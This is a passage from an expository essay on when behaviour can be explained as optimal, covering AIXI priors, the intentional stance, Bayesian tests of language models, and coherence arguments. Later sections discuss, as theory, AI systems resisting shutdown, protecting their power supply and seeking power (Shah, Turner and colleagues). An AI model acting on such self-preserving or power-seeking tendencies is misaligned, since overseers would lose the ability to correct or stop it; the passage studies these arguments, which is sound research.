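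Even for prediction, Young notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the bound on errors as large as we like. If the shortest program in a language has more than m bits, nothing guarantees that any of the first m predictions will be correct. Someone who observes only a short record of predictions therefore has some of the same freedom to explain it by choosing a prior as someone who observes actions.

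### Looking for a natural language

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural choices, but "natural" has proved hard to define. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another. The weights were supposed to settle into a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

Another proposal is to fix a reference language and accept only languages with short translators to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Judging by their figures, a limit on translator length would also exclude only dogmas about complicated policies, and could easily allow dogmas about simple ones such as "always play left" or "do nothing". Running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. Translating in the other direction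 takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary language, the policy and ε.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can coordinate on because it stands out. This would keep the hidden constants in theorems small and seems a sensible convention for theorists, but their agreement is not evidence about what a particular agent believes.

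Averaging over languages still leaves an arbitrary choice, that of the mixture's weights. Young proves that mixtures of universal priors form exactly the same class as the universal priors themselves. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a theory predicts only what holds for every universal machine. This works for some long-run claims about sequences. For an AIXI with a finite lifetime, it would leave no predictions about what the agent does, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior.

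### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and then never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. A better prior would not completely solve this. Leike reports Laurent Orseau's result that, for any prior over all computable environments, the Bayes-optimal agent will in some environments eventually treat its current strategy as good enough, stop exploring and miss a later improvement.

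Leike discusses two agents that explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain enough information. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Lattimore proved that BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero, provided the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling also tends to zero. Both results hold for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, so either agent would eventually give the right-hand slot machine a fair trial.

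Exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent, because an agent that tries everything will also try the actions that lead into traps. Once it is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally from then on. Restricting the possible environments can avoid this problem. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its planning horizon keeps growing, then even an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best achievable value. This result depends on the substantial assumption that every mistake is reversible.

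Exploration is more useful for building an agent than for explaining one. The guarantees concern the limit, so they allow any behaviour in the first thousand or million steps. Neither of these agents always maximizes expected reward under its prior, so an observer who uses one of them to explain behaviour gives up the claim that the behaviour is Bayes-optimal.

### Choosing beliefs and goals together

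AIXI receives its reward as an input, whereas in the framework that McGregor and colleagues use to formalize Dennett's intentional stance, the observer invents both the environment and the goal. The observer imagines a teleo-environment, which takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system never sees. The goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once. If the system's policy is optimal in some teleo-environment, the observer may ascribe the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system, even if the imagined environment is nothing like the real one.

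Every system can be interpreted as acting optimally in some teleo-environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the example of a "doom environment", where success never occurs, so every policy is optimal with a success probability of zero. A stricter requirement is that a policy be the only optimal one in some teleo-environment, and the paper proves that exactly the deterministic policies meet it.

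To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, they construct a test for each one. At each step, the environment returns a random sensor reading and signals success with probability 3/4. If the system ever departs from the policy, the doom environment takes over. A system that follows the policy forever succeeds at some point with probability 1, compared with 3/4 for one that departs at the first action and 15/16 for one that departs at the second. Because the readings are random, the test covers the system's response to every possible input. The chance of success at each step has to be below 1, because otherwise the goal would already be achieved and later behaviour would not matter.

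A random policy is never the only optimal one. Its success probability is a weighted average of the success probabilities of other policies, and at least one of those must succeed with at least the average probability.

The test environment closely resembles the dogmatic prior, with doom in place of zero reward. But McGregor and colleagues can choose what counts as success, so they don't need the policy to be computable or to have a sufficiently high expected reward, as Leike and Hutter did. McGregor and colleagues conclude that it is challenging to distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour. A clockwork toy that always turns left is the only optimal solution to some problem, just as a deterministic chess program is.

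McGregor and colleagues show that if a system faces no limits on memory or computation, there is always a sensible rule for changing the ascribed beliefs as evidence arrives, so requiring one doesn't exclude any interpretations. The rule differs slightly from ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a robot has to get at least one message through to its base. It has sent one, which arrived with probability 0.9, but it gets no acknowledgement. A second message can get through only by radio if the first arrived, and only by cable if the first was lost. Ordinary updating puts a 90% probability on radio being the channel that works, but the robot should use the cable, because its choice matters only if the first message was lost.

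The general rule is to update on the system's actions and sensor readings, and on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. If a policy is optimal in a teleo-environment, then after any possible history the rest of the policy is optimal in the teleo-environment updated in this way. The observer can also restore ordinary Bayesian updating by switching to an imagined environment in which success can occur only once. So for an unlimited system, requiring consistent updating cannot rule out the explanation.

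The framework also does not determine a unique interpretation. The classic theorems that derive a utility function from preferences determine it up to fairly simple transformations, such as a change of scale, but the teleo-environments that specify a single policy can differ completely in character. McGregor and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because it captures the idea that an observer can apply the intentional stance in more than one way. But they acknowledge that the framework cannot identify the systems for which the stance is more useful than a physical description. They suspect that identifying those systems, like ranking the interpretations, depends on the limits on what real systems can compute.

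### Limits on memory and computation

Limiting computation does not solve the problem if the choice of language remains free. Hutter proposed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time. It uses a program only if it can find a short enough proof that the program never overstates the reward it will achieve. Leike shows that AIXItl is vulnerable to both the dogmatic and the indifference priors, and adds a third bad prior, named after Kurt Gödel. This prior is based on a language whose interpreter also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and programs run as normal. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never prove that any program does not overstate its reward, and it takes no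 actions.

McGregor and colleagues instead limit the policies. They call a policy optimal within a class if no other policy in the class does better, and the class can represent a limit such as a small memory. Their example adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs to take the second but cannot remember passing any. The driver can choose only the probability p of continuing at each exit. Success requires continuing once and then turning off, which has probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where the driver succeeds a quarter of the time, while a driver with a memory would always succeed.

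Under the memory limit, only a random policy is optimal. By the same calculation, a driver who needs the third exit should continue with probability 2/3. In this example, the limit allows unique explanations of behaviour that had no unique explanation before.

The memory limit also breaks the rule for updating beliefs. After passing one exit, the driver would succeed in the updated environment by turning off at once, but still tosses the coin. McGregor and colleagues prove that the rule holds for any class in which a system can follow one permitted policy and switch to another after a particular history. A system with a small memory can't do this because it would need to remember when to switch.

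These results make an agent's limits relevant to which beliefs an observer can ascribe to it, but the observer needs separate evidence for those limits. Formally, the class of available policies can be any set. An observer who chose the class after watching the system could include only the observed policy, which would then be the only optimal policy in every environment. An engineer who has measured a robot's memory cannot do this, because the measurement determines which other policies the robot could have followed.

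## Language models as Bayesian predictors

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It can also learn from its prompt. If the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, the model will usually translate the next English word too, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many explain it as Bayesian inference.

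On this explanation, the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, the model has a prior over those tasks, and the examples in the prompt shift probability towards the tasks that fit them. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting prediction as an average over tasks z:

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | z) × p(z | prompt)

We have good reason to expect language models to behave somewhat like Bayesian predictors. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the Bayesian predictor for a mixture of tasks is, by definition, the one that adapts to them fastest on average. Training a network to predict well should therefore push it towards that predictor. But explaining a model's behaviour as Bayesian is informative only if some model could fail to fit the explanation.

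### Every predictor conditions on its past

Consider a program that predicts coin tosses. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. On the second toss, it gives heads 0.8 if the first toss was heads and 0.4 if it was tails. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of each pair of tosses:

| First two tosses | Probability |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
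| Tails, heads | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Tails, tails | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

We can treat the right-hand column as a prior over whole sequences. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule eliminates the two sequences that begin with tails and rescales the others. Two heads then has probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which matches the program's prediction.

Every language model can likewise be described as a Bayesian predictor under some prior, because the probabilities it gives successive tokens multiply to give a probability for the whole text. This is true even of a model that ignores its prompt and gives each token the same probability at every position. So the claim that a model learns from its prompt by Bayesian inference cannot be false unless it restricts the prior. The prior that makes it true is a copy of the model's predictions, much as AIXI's dogmatic prior was built around a policy.

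*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proves the less trivial result that for any predictor, some Bayesian predictor has a long-run average loss at least as low. The data come from one process in an arbitrary set, and the Bayesian predictor is a mixture, or weighted average, of processes in that set, with the weights acting as a prior. The same mixture does at least as well as the given predictor whichever process in the set generates the data, so mixtures form an essentially complete class.

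Ryabko's theorem holds for any set of processes, whereas the complete class theorem needed extra conditions when there were infinitely many states. But Ryabko's theorem covers only logarithmic loss. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) also shows that after n symbols, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds the rival's by at most 8 log n plus a smaller term. With base-2 logarithms, the main term is about 80 bits over the first thousand symbols and 160 over the first million.

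These theorems compare losses rather than predictions. They show that a mixture could do about as well as a given language model, but not that the model is a mixture of any interesting set of processes.

The choice of set also matters. If the true process lies outside it, every Bayesian mixture may fall steadily further behind the best process in the set, even when some other predictor keeps up. Ryabko therefore recommends a set large enough to include the true process. But if the set contains every possible sequence, a predictor can do no better than give all symbols equal probability forever, because some sequence always continues with the symbol the predictor considered less likely. Someone explaining a model's behaviour faces a similar trade-off, since more predictors fit some prior when the set of processes is larger.

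### When order should not matter

One useful restriction is to assume that the order of the observations carries no information. A predictor is exchangeable if it gives a sequence the same probability as any reordering of it. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable predictor of an endless series of coin tosses behaves as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias and the predictor had a prior over that bias. Conversely, every prior over biases produces an exchangeable predictor.

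The coin program is not exchangeable, because it gives heads-tails a probability of 0.1 and tails-heads a probability of 0.2. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, both sequences have probability θ(1 − θ). They remain equally probable after averaging over any prior on θ, so no such prior can produce the program's probabilities.

After k heads in n tosses of a coin, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. Heads-tails then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does tails-heads. Order doesn't affect the probability of longer sequences either, because Laplace's rule is the Bayesian predictor that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias.

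Another way to check a predictor does not require reordering the tosses. If a predictor is exchangeable, its current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after the next toss, weighted by the probability it gives each result. This is called the martingale property. Laplace's rule starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages to 1/2. The coin program starts at 0.5, but its next prediction averages 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

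Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results contain no new evidence, so they should not, on average, change the model's prediction for the next real patient.

The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, then 0.6 forever if that toss was heads and 0.4 forever if it was tails. Its prediction changes only after the first toss, and the two possible new values average 0.5, so it has the martingale property. But it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.12 and tails-heads-heads 0.08, so it isn't exchangeable, and no prior over the coin's bias would produce its predictions.

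Someone can still defend the original coin program as Bayesian by dropping the assumption that order doesn't matter. The program is Bayes-optimal for an observer who is certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time after heads and 40% after tails. This belief would be strange for a coin, though a similar one about wet and dry days would be sensible. A failed test therefore counts against the combination of Bayesian inference and the assumption about order, not against Bayesian inference alone.

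Even an exchangeable predictor's prior is hard to identify from short sequences. For example, a prior that puts half its weight on a probability of heads of about 21% and half on about 79% gives every sequence of up to three coin tosses the same probability as Laplace's rule does. Their predictions first differ on the fourth toss. After three heads, this prior gives another head a probability of 78%, while Laplace's rule gives 80%.

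### Martingale tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested several language models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and repeatedly had it generate 25 or 100 more tosses. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, the models fell outside the range more often.

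They also tested the models on numbers from a normal distribution, where every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. A third experiment used written descriptions of whether each patient had a symptom and a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed that test.

The choice of a uniform prior has little effect on the coin results. Falck and colleagues report that a prior heavily skewed towards low biases changed the expected range by only about 0.0001, because 50 tosses outweigh either prior. Failing the test therefore counts against almost every reasonable prior over biases.

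The longer runs are harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues note that a model might approximate Bayesian inference well but have a small chance of going wrong at each step. If that chance is 1%, the model has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100 steps. They therefore rely mainly on short runs.

They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This seems right for these models if the hypothesis includes exchangeability. But order matters in ordinary text, and a prior over processes with memory could account for the failures of models trained on it. Such a prior would not help the drug company, because the order of patients in its trial is irrelevant.

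In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property in a setting closer to everyday use. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one long reply, and calculated the exact probability it gave each option before each answer. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift violates the martingale property because the model had seen nothing new except its own answers.

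Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to ask the question five separate times and put those answers in the prompt. The other was to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Fine-tuning substantially reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on questions from three benchmarks.

They suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's true beliefs, which it cannot access at the start. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful for the basic version of the procedure. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's repeated answers were 50% accurate, compared with 78% for its direct answers. Adding the five separate answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%.

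Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient, and that reducing violations did not always improve calibration. A model that answered C to every question with complete certainty would have no drift. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites their study in a proposal to test and train models for coherence, which for probabilities means that no set of bets could guarantee the model a loss. He stresses that coherence does not restrict a model's prior, so a perfectly coherent model could still have a terrible one.

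### Priors fixed in advance

When a model fails one of these tests, a researcher can usually find a richer prior that fits its behaviour. Bowers and Davis objected to this freedom in psychology when they complained about "just-so stories". The remedy in both fields is to take the prior from a source other than the behaviour being explained, and the reply by Griffiths and colleagues was most convincing for priors of this kind. Psychologists have to measure such a prior, but researchers who train their own networks can choose the distribution of tasks the network learns from.

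Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, and each example paired eight numbers with an output, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights were the same throughout a prompt, and the network had to predict the output for eight new numbers. Each set of eight weights was a task, and the researchers controlled how many different tasks appeared in training.

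The researchers could therefore compare the network's behaviour with two priors. The first gives equal probability to each training task and none to anything else. The second is the normal distribution from which they drew the training tasks. Suppose there is one input, the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and the examples in a prompt have a slope of 2.2. As the examples accumulate, a predictor with the first prior will settle on 3, the closer of the two training slopes, while a predictor with the second will approach 2.2.

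With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor with the first prior and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like the predictor with the second prior. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training on the same tasks brought it closer to the second predictor, even though matching the first would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it was not optimal for the tasks the network had trained on. The claim that the network was Bayesian with respect to its training tasks was therefore testable, and it was false above the threshold.

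Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings. In one, the network predicts the next colour in a sequence of balls drawn from an urn. Their "memorizing predictor" gives probability only to urns from training. If there were two, one 90% red and the other 20% red, it gives red a probability of 89% after three red balls. The "generalizing predictor" allows for any urn. With two colours it is Laplace's rule, which gives red a probability of 80% after the same three balls.

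They model the trained network as a weighted average of these two predictors. The weights depend on how the network trained:

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

Here N is the number of training steps. The loss advantage is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training tasks. The complexity penalty is larger when the memorizing predictor takes longer to describe, and it also depends on a third parameter, β. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the loss advantage and the network generalizes. Later, the loss advantage can outweigh the penalty, and the network begins to memorize.

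Wurgaft and colleagues estimated only α, β and γ from the networks' behaviour. Their model explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in the regression setting and matched 92% of the networks' classifications. In the urn setting, the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the networks' was 0.97. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalizing predictor is optimal for the wider distribution of tasks, and a preference for simplicity can make it a rational choice even for a network exposed only to the training tasks.

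This resembles the move that Bowers and Davis criticized, since a new prior rescues an explanation that had failed. But the model has only three adjustable numbers, and it also predicted behaviour in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to set them. For example, it implied that doubling the number of tasks should more than double the time before memorizing takes over, and this was largely true of the networks. However, Wurgaft and colleagues still inferred the strength of the preference for simplicity from the networks' behaviour, and the fits cover only sequences from the training tasks.

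Nobody can write down the mixture of tasks in a commercial language model's training text. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead specified the prior as part of the test. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The 624 possible users differ in their preferences for price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The benchmark is a "Bayesian Assistant" that starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and updates exactly using Bayes' rule.

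After five rounds, the Assistant chose the right flight 81% of the time. Eight ordinary language models scored between 37% and 58%, and human participants scored 47%. Guessing would give 33%. Most of the models barely improved after the first round.

A different prior could explain the low scores, but it would not easily explain why Qiu and colleagues found no meaningful improvement even with 30 rounds. A Bayesian predictor that gives every type of user some weight, and expects choices to reflect preferences, should learn as it sees more choices.

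They then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on the Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the models' scores rose to between 68% and 76%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raised scores only to between 53% and 62%. The models trained on the Assistant's recommendations also did better at recommending hotels and products in an online shop, although they had not been trained on either task.

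Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). The model agreed with the Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time after training on the Assistant's guesses, and 69% after training on the correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure. This is some evidence of exchangeability, though a model could keep the same average while changing many individual answers. When the model trained on the Assistant's guesses was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and only 17% to its third, so its mistakes tended to be reasonable.

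The Assistant is the best possible predictor only for users who match its assumptions. Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to choose flights for themselves. The original language models now did well after one round, though they still did not improve with more, probably because their priors already favoured cheaper flights. The models trained on the Assistant's guesses did better with these people than the Assistant did. The Assistant's model assumes that users always follow their preferences, but the participants often chose against the ones they had stated.

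## The twitching robot and the reward that fits every policy

Even an observer who knows exactly what a system believes can make its behaviour look optimal by choosing a suitable reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for any policy in any Markov decision process. In each state, the reward is 0 for every action that the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every action that it never takes. A system that follows the policy collects a total of 0, the highest possible, so the policy is optimal.

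If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, because any other policy takes a penalized action somewhere. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that spins on the spot in the kitchen and drives into the wall in the hall perfectly maximizes a reward copied from that behaviour. If the policy is random and has some chance of taking each available action, every reward is 0 and all policies are optimal.

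Skalse and colleagues note that an earlier version of this result used rewards that depend on the whole history. Their rewards depend only on the current state and action, so requiring rewards to ignore the past would not rule out any policy that ignores the past.

### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah used a similar construction in 2018. He imagined a robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. Like the dead robot in the corner, it maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does after each possible history and 0 to anything else.

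If Shah's robot breaks down, the observer adds that its utility function assigned 1 to breaking down at that moment. The robot is not trying to twitch as much as possible. A capable robot with that goal would have a reason to protect its power supply and stop people switching it off.

The version with ones and zeros can fail when a run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy takes it off a ledge on its tenth step, ending the run with a score of 10. If the robot stepped aside once and then returned to its policy, it would lose one point but might gain hundreds. The penalties that Skalse and colleagues use avoid this problem because no run can total more than 0.

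Shah was criticizing the argument that highly intelligent systems will avoid predictable losses, will therefore look to us as if they maximize expected utility, and so will be dangerous if their utility functions are even slightly wrong. But the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility, and it is harmless. Shah concluded that these "coherence arguments" alone do not show that an intelligent system will pursue goals. He thought people might well build systems that do, but that the case for this has to come from facts about how people build AI.

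Redefining the outcomes can also remove a cycle of preferences, as in the tea and coffee example. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that two outcomes can differ only in when they occur, so an agent that pays to trade its way back to where it started may have valued different things at different times. AI Impacts gives the ordinary example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This person wanted to spend time in Paris, so they have not been cheated.

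### What the reward may depend on

One reply to Shah is that utility should depend on the state of the world, not on actions or histories. A house with two rooms is enough to test this. At each step an agent can stay or switch rooms, so there are four deterministic policies: always stay, always switch, go to the left room and stay, and go to the right room and stay.

If the reward can depend on both the room and the action, each of the four is uniquely optimal for some reward, by the construction above. Now suppose that the reward depends only on the room the agent is in after each move. Let the left room be worth 1 and the right room 0, with a discount of 0.9. The total discounted rewards are:

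| Policy | Starting on the left | Starting on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always switch | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Go left and stay | 10 | 10 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 0 |

If one room is worth more than the other, the only policy that is optimal from both starting points is to go to that room and stay there. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only when the rooms are worth the same, in which case every policy is. So an agent that keeps switching isn't maximizing a reward that depends only on the room it is in, unless it is indifferent between the rooms.

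Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, find the same pattern in a larger environment. When only states carry rewards, it is never uniquely optimal to alternate between two states if the agent could stay in either. Alternating can be uniquely optimal if the agent can't stay. For example, if it were forced out of the right-hand room after one step, an agent that valued that room would have to keep going out and coming back in.

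Restricting the reward to states therefore gives the explanation some content, but only if the observer fixes the list of states in advance. Suppose each room has a lamp that lights up when the agent's last move was a switch. There are now four states, since each room can be lit or unlit. A reward of 1 for being in a lit room makes "always switch" uniquely optimal again, although the reward still depends only on the state. Most real environments contain traces of past actions, such as tyre marks, log files and memories, so an observer can often get the same result by including these traces in the state.

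Shah thought that anyone who assumes an AI system's utility depends only on states needs to give a reason. People also care about how things come about, for example when they want to win a game without cheating. Training may provide a reason. If developers reward a system for results, a policy that wastes its moves going in circles will usually score badly, and training will tend to remove it. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to care about results, but it depends on how they are trained and does not follow from the coherence arguments.

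### What the system would have done

Another reply is that Shah's argument relies on observing too little of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent starts in the left room and stays there for 1,000 steps. Both "always stay" and "go left and stay" fit this history. Putting the agent in the right room would distinguish the two policies. If it stays there too, it isn't maximizing a reward that values one room more than the other.

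This experiment helps only if the reward depends on the room alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, even knowing what the agent would do in every state can't rule out that it is maximizing some reward, because the construction by Skalse and colleagues takes the complete policy and builds a reward to fit it.

We can learn more by finding out how the agent ranks all four policies. Skalse and colleagues analyse the same environment under different labels, with a discount of 0.5 and an equal chance of starting in either room. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, and rewards for room and action can produce only 12 of them. The reason is that the values of the policies are linked. Whatever the rewards are, a little algebra shows that

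½ (go left) + ½ (go right) = ¾ (always stay) + ¼ (always switch)

where each name stands for that policy's expected total reward. If "always stay" and "always switch" were both better than each of the other two, the right-hand side would be larger than the left. So no reward function of this kind can produce that ranking.

An experimenter could test this by letting the agent choose which of two autopilots will control it. If the agent picked both "always stay" and "always switch" over each of the other autopilots, its choices would refute the claim that it maximizes any reward for rooms and actions. Economists use a comparable test, based on Afriat's theorem, for purchases at varying prices. Someone could still save the explanation by treating "always stay, when the alternative was go left" as a separate outcome, as with the cycle of tea, coffee and water.

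### When a maximizing model predicts best

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but proposes calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing some utility function. "Best" could mean that the model takes the least time or computation for its accuracy, or that it gives the shortest program for making the predictions.

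A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could simulate the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the movement whose consequences have a utility of 1. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot does not count as goal-directed.

The two-room house is too small for this test to be useful, because "stay if on the left, switch if on the right" is about as short as any description of a goal. In a house with 100 rooms, a list of actions for an agent that heads for the kitchen from wherever it starts needs 100 entries. An observer who already has a map can replace the list with "take the shortest route to the kitchen", and can also use that description to predict what the agent will do if somebody locks a door. Even in a bigger house, describing the twitching robot by a goal would be no shorter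 than describing its movements.

The replies to Fernandez raise two problems. The first is that the result depends on what the observer knows. Many people without technical training find it easiest to predict a laptop by treating it as if it had goals, even though laptops pose no risk of taking over the world. Measuring program length avoids this problem but leads to the second, which is that the result depends on the programming language. As with Solomonoff induction, changing the language changes the lengths by at most a constant, but for a simple system that constant could be larger than the difference between the two programs.

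The other, practical problem is that an observer must work out how an AI system behaves before finding out whether a maximizing model predicts it best. By then, the observer could check directly whether the system deceives people. This seems too pessimistic to me, because an observer can choose a model using the system's behaviour in some situations and then use the model to predict its behaviour in others, which is how we normally use knowledge of someone's goals.

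### A force towards goal-directedness

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that Shah confuses what is possible with what is probable. Coherence arguments may not rule out any behaviour, but they could still make some kinds of behaviour more common.

She also distinguished between a system's outward behaviour and its internal workings. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the program wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if its internal workings favour a better membership and more money, and weigh them inconsistently from one deal to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a competitor's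 more consistent program may replace it.

Grace expects that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed. If a program will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, depending on how the question is worded, the easiest fix is to settle on a rate of about twelve. The program is unlikely to acquire the goal of making one exact sequence of trades. Its goals stay much the same, and it wastes less in pursuing them.

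This is plausible, but Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists rough conditions for a system to correct itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority, respond to that risk by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The twitching robot meets none of these conditions, since it has no preferences that its twitching could frustrate.

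Grace's argument therefore applies to systems that already have something like preferences. Shah largely agreed with it on that assumption, but he thought the assumption already contained most of what the coherence arguments were supposed to prove. Grace's reply makes the claim easier to test, since an observer can inspect the internal workings of an AI system but not an arbitrary utility function. But the observer would still need a way to recognize a preference in those workings without inferring it from the behaviour.

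### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues, including Shah, ask how many reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. Suppose a robot can either shut down or stay on and eventually settle in one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on which of these four states it ends up in. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

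The general argument uses the same kind of symmetry. If the futures available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another, swapping the labels turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They measure a state's power by the reward per step an agent can collect from that state onward, averaged over reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

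This method does not exclude the twitching robot, but it makes the robot's utility function unusual. How unusual depends on what the reward can depend on. In the two-room house, if each room gets an independent random reward, "go left and stay" and "go right and stay" are each optimal half the time, and "always switch" is optimal with probability zero. If each combination of room and action gets its own random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about its long-run average, "always switch" is optimal about 29% of the time. If each complete history gets its own random utility, all 1,024 possible ten-step action sequences from a given room are equally likely to be best.

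So a count of rewards is informative only after the observer has decided which rewards to count and how to weight them. Turner and colleagues show that their main results hold for most distributions, which removes some of the arbitrariness. But developers do not choose reward functions at random, and the theorems concern optimal policies. Turner and colleagues leave the policies that training produces to future work.

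### Do the coherence theorems support the argument?

The replies so far mostly accept that a system which avoids predictable losses must act like a maximizer of expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes even this. The best-known candidate, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent that chooses between gambles. Such an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

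- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is low enough.

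The theorem is not about losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated choices, but Thornley objects that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

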